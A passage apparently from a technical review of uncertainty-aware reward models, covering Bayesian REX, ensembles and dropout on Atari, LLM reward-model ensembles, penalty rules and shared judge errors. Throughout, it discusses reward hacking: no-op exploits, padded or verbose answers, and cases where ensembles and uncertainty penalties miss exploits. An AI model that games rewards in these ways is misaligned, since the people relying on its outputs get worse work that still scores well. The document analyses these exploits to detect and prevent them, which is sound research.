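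The subtraction makes each network's average return for A exactly 0. This average cannot vary between networks, so A's bound mainly reflects luck in the game. The other policies' bounds also reflect differences between the networks. Comparing D's −304.0 with A's −119.5 in Beam Rider is therefore biased against D. It makes more sense to check whether a policy's bound is above 0, A's average. Only three of the 15 other saved agents pass this test: C and D in Enduro, and D in Space Invaders.

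The normal approximation avoids estimating a percentile directly from five values, but five networks also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. In 90% of cases, the estimate would be between 0.42 and 1.54 times the true value.

Larger ensembles don't always seem worthwhile in other applications. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 5 to 10 networks and reports no appreciable improvement beyond 10. However, it uses uncertainty to decide what an agent should explore, which doesn't require an accurate 5% bound.

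### Dropout in Atari

Dropout did almost the opposite. These scores are not relative to A:

| Game | Mean, A to D | Mean, no-op | Bound, A | Bound, B | Bound, C | Bound, D | Bound, no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 20.9 to 63.5 | 171.2 | −1.5 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 11.0 | −3,385.7 |
| Breakout | 10.8 to 56.0 | 6,050.7 | 5.2 | 17.7 | 24.1 | 28.5 | 3,912.4 |
| Seaquest | 98.9 to 279.6 | 16,211.1 | 49.5 | 194.8 | 213.2 | 214.2 | 10,478.5 |
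| Enduro | 541.7 to 663.3 | 1,084.1 | 398.0 | 401.0 | 409.3 | 422.3 | 849.8 |
| Space Invaders | 10.6 to 28.9 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 15.6 | −8.6 |

Both the means and the bounds order all 30 pairs of saved agents correctly, but this is only a small improvement over run length alone, which orders 28 correctly.

The no-op policy had a higher mean than all four saved agents in Beam Rider, Breakout, Seaquest and Enduro, so only those games tested whether the bound could reveal the exploit. It did so clearly in Beam Rider but not in the other three. In Space Invaders, the no-op policy ranked last on both measures.

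In the three games where the bound failed, doing nothing had a higher mean reward per frame than D's play. This is clearest in Enduro, where the no-op run was as long as A's and B's but had twice their mean, so survival time can't explain the difference.

### What determines the dropout spread

Because Brown and colleagues applied dropout only to the last layer, its effect on a policy's return can be worked out. Feature i contributes c_i = w_i Φ_i to the return, where w_i is its trained weight and Φ_i is the policy's feature count. If each contribution has a 50% chance of being switched off, then, apart from luck in the rollouts,

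mean / spread = Σ c_i / √(Σ c_i²)

This ratio measures how evenly the return is distributed across the features. It is √n when n features contribute equally and close to zero when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The formula does not depend on how well the demonstrations determine each weight, so a precisely determined weight adds as much spread as an equally large one that the demonstrations barely constrain. The corresponding formula for Bayesian REX does depend on this, because it uses the covariance of the sampled weights.

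The normal approximation gives a ratio of about 4.7 for the no-op policy in both Breakout and Seaquest, which is what about 22 equally contributing features would produce. Idling would therefore look safe under dropout in those games even if the demonstrations contained no information about its value. In Beam Rider the ratio is 0.08, which suggests that large contributions happened to cancel.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised the more general objection that the spread of a dropout distribution need not shrink as evidence accumulates. They proved that duplicating every example in the dataset leaves the distribution unchanged. Training minimises the average loss, which the duplication doesn't affect, so the trained weights stay the same, as does the dropout rate, which the researcher chose beforehand. In Bayesian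 inference, by contrast, seeing every example twice squares the likelihood and normally narrows the posterior.

Osband and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived, since real datasets grow by adding new examples. But the arbitrary dropout rate matters in practice. With the same trained weights, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 would halve the spread relative to the mean and raise the lower bounds of policies with positive means, without any new information about the reward.

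One remedy is to tune the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues note that this improves the approximation in the long run, but with no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it gets to exact inference. In a test on a single car part with two design variables, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found that dropout with learned rates gave intervals that covered all the test results, while a ten-network ensemble understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two. On image classification, however, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that ensembles were better calibrated than dropout and better at recognising unfamiliar images. Neither method is reliably better calibrated, so evaluators need to check calibration on their own task.

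### Giving an ensemble a prior

Training an ensemble's networks from different seeds doesn't guarantee that they will disagree about situations outside the data. Osband and colleagues give the example of an agent that has only seen rewards of zero. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero even in places the agent has never visited.

One proposal is to give each ensemble member a second network with random weights that are never trained. Training adjusts only the first network so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members learn to cancel out their random parts and agree where there are data, but the random parts can keep their predictions different elsewhere.

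For a linear model with normally distributed noise, a related procedure gives exact posterior samples. Each member adds fresh noise to the observed values y_i to get ỹ_i, draws random weights θ̃ from the prior, and finds the weights θ that minimise

Σ_i (ỹ_i − θ · x_i)² + (σ²/λ) ‖θ − θ̃‖²

where x_i are the inputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and λ that of the prior. The first term pulls θ towards the data, while the second keeps it near the random draw in directions that the data don't determine. Brown and colleagues' ensemble varied only the seeds and the clips. Random priors might have produced more disagreement about idling, but they would not have solved the problem of having only five members.

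### Limits of the Atari comparison

The three methods differ in their features and training data as well as in how they estimate uncertainty. Bayesian REX used features pre-trained on the label-free tasks, while the other two did not. Dropout learned from whole recordings, in which better play usually lasted longer, so it could learn to reward survival. The ensemble learned from short clips. If the two clips in each pair were equally long, any constant reward per frame would cancel out of the comparison, and the labels would not determine whether extra time was good or bad. This could explain why dropout favoured the no-op policy and the ensemble did not. Training an ensemble on whole recordings, and dropout on clips, would show how much of the difference comes from the data.

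The no-op runs in Breakout also differ in length, with 7,000 frames for Bayesian REX and 99,994 for the other two methods. If dropout's lower bound for the no-op policy grew at a constant rate per frame, it would overtake D's after about 730 frames, so dropout would have missed the exploit even in a 7,000-frame run. The shorter run does make Bayesian REX look better by comparison, since it would probably have missed the exploit too over 99,994 frames.

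Some of the published figures are doubtful. In Breakout, the two policies trained on Bayesian REX rewards averaged about 389 and 401 points, but the ensemble gave them mean returns of −5,389.5 and −3,168.5. Their lower bounds, −867.4 and −1,066.5, are higher than these means. This looks like a misprint, though it is possible if the lowest 5% of returns average below about −91,000 and −43,000. A few rollouts that got stuck until the emulator stopped could produce such values under the networks that assign the lowest rewards. The listed run lengths also contain errors. One Beam Rider policy averages 9,496 frames in the ensemble results and 1,380 in the dropout results.

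### Later tests on control tasks

Newer work has tested ensembles on control tasks, but mostly to train policies rather than to judge finished ones. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, placed a trap in a small grid world. Entering the trap gave a reward of 4 but went against the true objective, while reaching the real goal gave 10. The agent kept five estimates of each action's value and divided their average by a term that grew with their disagreement.

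Visits to the trap fell from 16.2 to 4. Measuring the disagreement without using it to choose actions barely helped, with 14.8 visits. Adding disagreement between simulated human annotators reduced visits to about 0, but Singha had programmed one annotator to give erratic rewards in the trap, so their disagreement marked the exploit by design. The full method avoided the exploit but still did not do the task well. Its true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent.

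*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes an ensemble of imitation learners among its baselines to test whether ensembling alone is enough. In a lunar landing game and a driving simulator, the paper's method predicted an expert's unseen actions well after one demonstration, while the other methods overfitted at first, though the difference shrank with more data. Twelve demonstrations of one Atari game are closer to the low-data case, where agreement within an ensemble deserves less trust.

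*Biased Dreams* (2026) studied agents that learn to predict the future in a compressed representation of the world. It found that ensemble disagreement about single steps stops tracking the accumulated error over long rollouts, and that the agent then overestimates its reward. These ensembles predict states rather than rewards, but the result is a reason not to treat low disagreement at each step as evidence that a long rollout is safe.

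### Which method to choose

If the reward can be written as a weighted sum of frozen features, there is little reason to replace Bayesian REX with an ensemble or dropout. Sampling takes minutes, while an ensemble of five requires training five networks. In Atari, Bayesian REX ranked ordinary policies almost as well as dropout did, and in Space Invaders it ranked strong new policies more sensibly than the ensemble did.

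One advantage of an ensemble is that its members can learn different features, whereas Bayesian REX ignores uncertainty about the features. A sensible compromise would be to pre-train several feature networks from different seeds and run the Bayesian REX sampler on each. A policy that does well with one set of features and badly with another needs a closer look.

When sampling is impossible, the Atari results favour an ensemble if accepting an exploit would be worse than rejecting good policies, and dropout if the aim is only to rank policies that resemble the demonstrations. Dropout is a poor choice for detecting exploits because it missed them in three of four real tests. With an ensemble as small as five networks, reporting each network's average return is better than calculating a 5% bound, because the separate averages show whether a low score comes from one network or all of them.

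## Ranking language-model outputs by uncertain rewards

A language reward model gives one score to a whole answer, whereas Atari gives rewards frame by frame. Longer answers therefore don't automatically accumulate more reward, although the reward model may have learned to favour them. The rest of the method still applies. Best-of-n selection and training both favour answers with high scores, some of which are high by mistake. An estimate of the uncertainty in each score can be used to rank answers with doubtful scores lower.

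### The penalty rule

The usual rule is

penalised score = mean score − k × uncertainty

The mean and the uncertainty can come from posterior samples, an ensemble or a formula, and the uncertainty is usually a standard deviation. A larger k makes the ranking more cautious, and k = 1.645 gives the normal approximation to the 5% lower bound.

In an invented example, a language model has written three answers to a mathematics question:

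| Answer | Mean score | Uncertainty | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Correct, unusual method | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Wrong, padded with confident steps | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Without a penalty, the wrong answer ranks first. The unusual correct answer ranks first when k is between 0.6 and 1.2, and the usual one does above that. If the wrong answer's uncertainty were only 0.2, it would rank first at every value of k, and the exploit would be missed.

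When comparing whole language models, it is better to average the scores over many prompts first, as Bayesian REX does with rollouts, and then subtract the penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the penalty is k times the uncertainty, every answer's score has an uncertainty of 1, and the errors on different prompts are independent. The average score over 100 prompts then has an uncertainty of only 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1k. Penalising each answer before averaging would subtract k.

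Adding a constant to a reward model's scores for all answers to a prompt doesn't change how the answers compare, so each model in an ensemble can end up with a different constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median or minimum score across the models is then meaningless.

The penalty also loses much of its effect. Suppose two answers have uncertainties of 0.2 and 1.0, and the constants vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. The measured uncertainties become √(0.2² + 3²) ≈ 3.01 and √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16, so the difference shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.16. Eisenstein and colleagues add a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term for its ensembles and calls it a crucial step that is often overlooked. If the ensemble is already trained, one can instead subtract each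 reward model's average score over the n candidates from its individual scores.

### Choosing the form of the penalty

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the estimated distribution of an answer's reward with a less favourable one. The adversary pays β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how different they are. The lowest total the adversary can reach, counting this cost, is

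effective reward = −β log( average of exp(−r/β) )

where the average runs over the sampled rewards r. If β is very large, changing the distribution is too expensive and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 3 and two give it −1. The mean is 2.2.

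| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule scores the answer much lower than any of the ten reward models did. Hahami and colleagues warn about this effect but still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, which have too few models to estimate the shape of the distribution.

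They also suggest setting k = 1/(2β), where β is the coefficient that training usually includes to keep the language model close to its starting point. They use the same β for both purposes only for simplicity. Best-of-n selection has no such coefficient, so the evaluator still has to choose k. With a variance penalty, this choice depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so k must be halved to keep the same ranking.

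Whether to penalize or reward uncertainty is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues show that averaging over the uncertainty without an adversary gives μ + σ²/(2β) when rewards are normally distributed, which is a bonus for uncertain answers. Bayes' rule alone doesn't justify a penalty, but a penalty is justified because selecting for high scores favors answers whose scores are too high by error.

### Three questions about an uncertainty estimate

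Research on uncertain reward models often mixes three questions:

- Is the uncertainty calibrated on held-out comparisons, meaning pairs of answers like those in the training data?
- Does the uncertainty rise on hacked outputs?
- Does penalising the uncertainty improve the true quality of the selected answers?

Good calibration doesn't ensure that uncertainty rises on hacked outputs. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits an error, and the reward model is confidently wrong about every such answer. In a random test set, these answers would add about 0.001 to the average calibration error, too little to notice. But if a language model writes 1,000 answers to each prompt, about 63% of prompts will get at least one exploit.

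Similarly, higher uncertainty on hacked outputs doesn't guarantee better selection, because the penalty can also cause false alarms.

### What ensembles caught and missed

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. They suspected that the ensemble's reward models were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained language model.

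Coste and colleagues measured quality instead, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label the training data for smaller reward models and later to score the answers those models favoured. Optimising against a single small reward model eventually leads to over-optimisation, in which that model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Ensembles reduced this effect, including with the two cautious rules. The gold score is available for every answer, but it measures agreement with another reward model, which may have its own errors.

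Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether shared pretraining makes the reward models in an ensemble too similar. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with the source. They used human preference labels for two of these tasks.

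The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and dialogue.

Reinforcement learning on the summaries made the reward models disagree more, especially when the language model could move far from its starting point. Disagreement rose less among reward models that shared a pretraining seed, which also overrated each other's highest-scoring answers. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation.

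Ensembles of five reward models led to better answers than single reward models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked best. Taking the lowest score was generally worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation. Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality in these tests with a larger reward model trained on the same data. Because its errors might resemble those of the smaller models, they also used PaLM 2, a separate language model, to judge which of two answers was better.

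Some exploits persisted even with the best ensembles. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Dialogue assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in an ensemble scored these habits highly, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

### Uncertainty from adapter weights

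Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. They fine-tune it with *adapters*, small matrices of trainable weights added to a frozen network. After training, they use a *Laplace approximation*, which treats the posterior over the adapter weights as a normal distribution centred on the trained values. The distribution is wider in directions where a small change to the weights has less effect on how well the reward model fits the data.

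The variance of an answer's score is then

variance = gᵀ Σ g

where Σ is the covariance of the weights and g lists how strongly the score responds to each weight. This is the square of the spread formula for Bayesian REX, with g in place of the feature counts. Answers far from the training data tend to depend on weights that the data leave uncertain, so they receive larger penalties.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a small 70-million-parameter one. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. As n increased, the answers selected by the small reward model alone eventually got lower gold scores. The penalty reduced this decline about equally whether they subtracted the standard deviation or the variance. It also had a stronger effect on the small model's scores as n increased, which suggests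 that uncertainty rises with more intense selection.

The paper's most striking example of hacking is an answer that endlessly repeats phrases about ensuring quality and compliance. The small reward model scored it 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. This answer came from reinforcement learning, but the tests of the penalty used best-of-n, so they don't show whether the penalty would have caught it.

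An ensemble without the Laplace approximation also clearly outperformed the single reward model. Yang and colleagues combined the two methods by assuming that the reward models' errors are independent. Under that assumption, averaging the scores of five equally uncertain reward models reduces the standard deviation to 45% of one model's. If the reward models make the same mistakes, averaging reduces the uncertainty much less, and the combined penalty is too small.

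### Tests on held-out comparisons

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four ways to estimate uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a language model that stays frozen
- an ensemble of eight adapters
- dropout with 20 masks
- a Bayesian linear head, which uses a Laplace approximation for the weights of a single linear layer on frozen features

The Bayesian linear head is the closest counterpart to Bayesian REX.

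Each method gives every answer an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* counts a comparison as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. It then ranks the methods by

ranking score = C / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − M / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

where A is the accuracy, C is the share of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and M is the share that are confident and mistaken. With A = 80%, C = 40% and M = 4%, the score is 0.476 − 0.111 = 0.365. Admitting uncertainty about a wrong prediction raises the score, but being uncertain about everything reduces it to zero.

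Two other metrics measure calibration. The expected calibration error is the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The bound calibration error measures only how far the observed frequencies fall outside the predicted range. A method can get a perfect bound calibration error by making its ranges extremely wide, so this metric means little without the ranking score.

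The study trained reward models on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on the smallest dataset.

The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that use frozen features did much better when they started from a model already tuned as a reward model. They did worse than the adapters and dropout when they started from a general-purpose language model. *RewardUQ* therefore recommends starting from a tuned reward model but does not definitively recommend one method over the others. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

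For the two model sizes examined more closely, all methods had an expected calibration error below 0.1 and a bound calibration error below 0.01. These results cover only held-out comparisons. The study excluded reinforcement learning by design, so it doesn't show which method would best detect hacked outputs.

The multiplier k needs to be recalibrated if the Bayesian linear head is reused for lower bounds. To save computation, *RewardUQ* omits a factor of at most 1/4 that should weight each comparison in the posterior. Where the data outweigh the prior, this makes the calculated standard deviation at most half of what the full approximation would give.

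Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also report results on held-out data in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their method, UARM, predicts several percentiles of an answer's rating instead of a single score. It uses the median as the score and the width of an interval around the median as the uncertainty. It then uses conformal prediction to adjust the intervals on a separate calibration set until they contain the actual rating at least 90% of the time.

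To test the method, they kept the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty and measured how well the reward model predicted their ratings. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain:

| Dataset | Random half | Best rival method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

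Low uncertainty therefore identifies answers whose ratings are easier to predict. UARM's small lead over the other methods is harder to interpret, because each method makes its own predictions and selects its own half of the answers. A method could get a better result through better predictions alone, without better uncertainty estimates.

Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves the trained language model, but their experiments only test prediction on held-out data. They leave reinforcement learning results for future work. They illustrate the intended benefit with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A verbose answer scores 20 and a good one scores 8, so ordinary training would reinforce the verbose answer and discourage the good one. They state that UARM would give the verbose answer a wide interval, but they did not measure this.

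The interval shows how much ratings vary among similar answers, not how few similar answers the reward model has seen, so an exploit unlike anything in the training data could still get a narrow interval. The 90% guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may become less reliable when training changes the answers substantially.

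### Measuring novelty directly

Yu and colleagues measure how unusual an answer is, without estimating a distribution of rewards. Their method, called caution, has four steps:

1. Let the language model write ordinary answers to a set of training prompts.
2. Run these answers through the reward model and record the activations of one of its internal layers.
3. Train a second, smaller network to predict those activations from the prompt and the answer.
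4. For a new answer, measure the prediction error and subtract a multiple of it from the reward.

The second network should predict accurately for familiar kinds of answers and poorly for others. Training it requires no preference labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on school mathematics problems and tested it on new problems of the same kind, on harder mathematics, and on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers, first at the best n and then at n = 512:

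| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward minus novelty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Lowest novelty only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

At n = 512, the penalty raised accuracy on all three test sets. This is good evidence that the penalty improves true quality, because the problems have known answers and can be graded without a second reward model.

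But choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward worked even better on the two harder sets. Using the reward model did more harm than good there, so the gains don't show that the penalty can separate the model's reliable scores from its unreliable ones. The school mathematics results are better evidence that it can, because combining reward and novelty beat using either alone, though it beat novelty by only about one percentage point.

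In one example from Yu and colleagues, a long, wrong answer to a word problem got the highest reward of 1,000 candidates, but the penalty moved it down to 996th place. The answer lacked the required final line with the result, which they think probably made it look unusual. This suggests that the detector responds to formatting, which is useful when exploits tend to break the format, but it may miss a well-formatted exploit.

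Accuracy at n = 512 on school mathematics was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's activations, but at most 74.9% when it predicted the outputs of a random network instead. The versions of the second network with the lowest prediction error on ordinary answers selected worse answers, probably because their error was also low on unusual answers.

Yu and colleagues support the method with a proof for a simplified case. They assume that the learned reward is correct about the features that determine true quality, but also responds to irrelevant ones. Let ρ be the variance that irrelevant features add to the learned reward, divided by the variance from the relevant ones. Best-of-n then achieves, on average, a fraction

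1 / √(1 + ρ)

of the true reward of the best candidate. With ρ = 1, this is about 71%. A penalty that closely tracks the irrelevant features does better, and its relative loss vanishes as n grows.

This explains why best-of-n falls short of the best candidate, but not why accuracy drops. The fraction doesn't depend on n, so in this model the true reward of the selected answer keeps rising with n. The proof also assumes that unusual features never make an answer better, so it can't show how often the penalty would reject good unfamiliar answers.

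### A Bayesian reward model without a penalty

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a posterior in a method that aims to prevent the reward model from learning irrelevant cues such as length. The reward is a weighted sum of factors computed from the answer, and both the factors and the weights must be non-negative. The prior favours values near zero, so only a few factors should matter for each answer. Both the factors and the weights have probability distributions during training, but the method doesn't subtract the uncertainty from the score.

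After training on 40,000 comparisons with a small language model, the method reached 72.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary reward model and 65.2% for an ensemble. In a best-of-n test, its choices continued to agree with a gold reward model, while the ordinary reward model's choices showed reward hacking.

The reinforcement learning results are weaker than they first appear. Duan and colleagues trained two language models and report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points over eight benchmarks, but averaging the individual scores in the same table gives gains of only 7.47 and 0.17 points. Nearly all of the first model's gain comes from a reading test and a trivia test, with trivia accuracy rising from 32.6% to 72.0%. The other six benchmarks improved by an average of 0.6 points. Preference training is unlikely to teach a model that many new facts, so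 the jump in trivia probably reflects a change in how it presents its answers. For the second model, four of the five rival methods had a higher average.

Two experts also preferred the first trained model's answers to the original model's in 51% of cases and the original's in 31%, with the rest tied. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers in 50% of cases and the original's in 22%. These comparisons show that the training helped, but isolating the effect of the Bayesian method would require a comparison with a model trained in the same way on an ordinary reward.

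The clearest test of irrelevant cues uses pairs in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted. On these pairs, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 with the ordinary reward model to 0.123 with the new one. Accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

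## Why an exploit can pass with little uncertainty

The posterior spread measures only how much the sampled reward functions differ, so they can share a large error without widening it. In Seaquest, the no-op policy passed because nearly all the sampled reward functions rewarded it for staying alive. Similarly, even the best language-model ensembles failed to catch some bad behaviors because every reward model scored those behaviors highly.

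### Equal feature counts give equal scores

In Bayesian REX, a policy's return under a sampled weight vector w is w · Φ_π. Suppose two policies, π and π′, have the same feature counts, so Φ_π = Φ_π′. Then

w · Φ_π = w · Φ_π′ for every w

The two policies get the same return under each sampled reward function, so they have the same mean, spread, lower bound and CVaR. Using a stricter percentile or drawing more samples would not separate them. Subtracting one policy's return from the other's would not help either, because the difference is zero in every sample.

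Their true returns can still differ. Write the true reward as R\*(s) = w\* · φ(s) + g(s), where g(s) is whatever the features leave out, and let G_π be the total of g over a rollout of π, averaged over rollouts. Then

true return of π − true return of π′ = G_π − G_π′

and nothing in the argument limits the size of this difference.

If g is zero, the same algebra is reassuring. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result that, when rewards are linear in the features, matching an expert's feature counts is enough to imitate the expert, even though those counts don't determine the weights. But the survey adds that features inevitably miss some of what the expert cared about.

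### When a relevant feature was never learned

For example, suppose the network for a shooting game represents shots but not hits. Each hit is worth one point, and every demonstrator hits with a quarter of their shots. The reward inferred from their recordings is then about 0.25 per shot, with a spread of, say, 0.02.

| Policy | Shots | Hits | Mean | Spread | 5% lower bound | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
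| Ordinary | 100 | 25 | 25 | 2 | 21.7 | 25 |
| Good | 400 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 86.8 | 100 |
| Exploit: fires at nothing | 400 | 0 | 100 | 8 | 86.8 | 0 |

The exploit ties with the good policy, and its lower bound is four times the ordinary policy's. More recordings from the same demonstrators would make this worse. If the extra recordings halved the uncertainty about the reward per shot, the exploit's lower bound would rise to 93.4.

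New labels can't fix the problem while the features are frozen. Suppose an evaluator notices the exploit and ranks it below the good policy. Both have the same return under every w, so the Bradley-Terry likelihood of this label is always one half, and the posterior doesn't change. Ranking the exploit below the ordinary policy changes the weights, but lowers the good policy's score by exactly as much as the exploit's.

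In Seaquest, adding a ranked recording of the no-op policy did correct the ranking. The features there must therefore distinguish idling from play, so the shared error must have been in the weights.

Brown and colleagues observe that images reconstructed from the Space Invaders features follow the enemy ships but seem to ignore the player's ship. They think the features probably contain the player's position anyway. If they don't, the reward function could respond to the player's dodging only through its effects on the rest of the screen.

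### Noticing a missing feature

Brown and colleagues leave detecting missing features to future work. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had already proposed a way to do this for robots with a few hand-written features. They infer β, the confidence in the demonstrator, together with the reward weights instead of fixing it in advance. If even the best weights make the demonstrations look almost random, the inferred β is low for every weight vector. The robot can then conclude that none of its reward functions explains what the person is doing.

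In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot's features were movement efficiency and the distances to a table and a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a distance that no feature represented, confidence was low for all weights, as it should be.

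The method failed when people started from a different position, where some paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. From those paths, the robot confidently inferred that people cared about the laptop. The shooting game has the same problem, because shots and hits always rise together in the demonstrations.

The check would almost never detect a problem in the Atari experiments. Fitting the ranking of 12 recordings requires w · (Φ_{k+1} − Φ_k) > 0 for each of the 11 neighbouring pairs. With 64 features, the 11 difference vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so some w satisfies all 11 conditions. Some w would almost certainly fit a randomly shuffled ranking too, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the features are relevant. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the more reward functions a robot can represent, the more human input it needs before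 none of them fits. A better check for Atari would be to predict the ranking of recordings not used in pre-training or sampling, though this too would miss a feature that is correlated with a learned one in all the recordings.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds a way for a robot to learn missing features. When the known features can't explain a person's correction, the robot asks the person to guide it from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is weak, and learns the feature from these movements. The robot can detect a missing feature automatically only from corrections made while it is acting. For recorded demonstrations, the method in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) has the person teach every feature separately first.

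Demonstrations can also mislead a robot about features it does have. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. Standard methods treat this variation as evidence that the distance hardly matters, so the sampled reward functions can agree on a weight for it that is much too small. Merker and colleagues look for features that vary widely across demonstrations and ask the person for new demonstrations that address them, which recovered the reward better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such detection to choose which comparisons to ask about. Neither method can discover a feature that is not already on a list of candidates.

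### Shared and individual errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse shared errors mathematically for panels of *judges*, which are reward models or language models that score answers. They first put all the scores on a common scale. Judge j's score for an answer a is then

r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)

where q(a) is the answer's true quality. The offset b_j is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. The error e_j(a) depends on the answer and averages zero over the candidates.

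In the simplest case, the error has two independent parts, e_j = c + u_j. The shared part c is the same for all judges, while the individual part u_j differs. Averaging over J judges leaves c untouched and reduces the variance of the individual part by a factor of J:

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel's average, contains only the individual part (if the judges' offsets are equal):

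expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

For two panels of four judges, each judge having a total error variance of 1, this gives:

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated judges | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Independent judges | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The independent judges disagree more than twice as much as the other panel, but their average is far more accurate. Choosing the panel with less disagreement would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

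### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared part

One might hope that a cleverer statistic than disagreement could detect the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, unless it uses outside information or further assumptions. Take any function h(a) that averages zero over the candidate answers, and define a second possible world in which

q′(a) = q(a) + h(a) and e′_j(a) = e_j(a) − h(a)

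The scores in this world are q′ + b_j + e′_j = q + h + b_j + e_j − h = r_j, as before. Every statistic that uses only the scores, including the disagreement, is therefore the same in both worlds. But the true qualities and the shared errors each differ by h.

Suppose every judge gives one answer a 2 and another a 5. In the first world, these are the true qualities. In the second world, h is +3 for the first answer and −3 for the second, so the true qualities are 5 and 2, and every judge has them the wrong way round. The judges are unanimous in both worlds, so adding more judges who give the same scores would not help distinguish the two. Only outside evidence about the answers, such as a checked solution, can do that.

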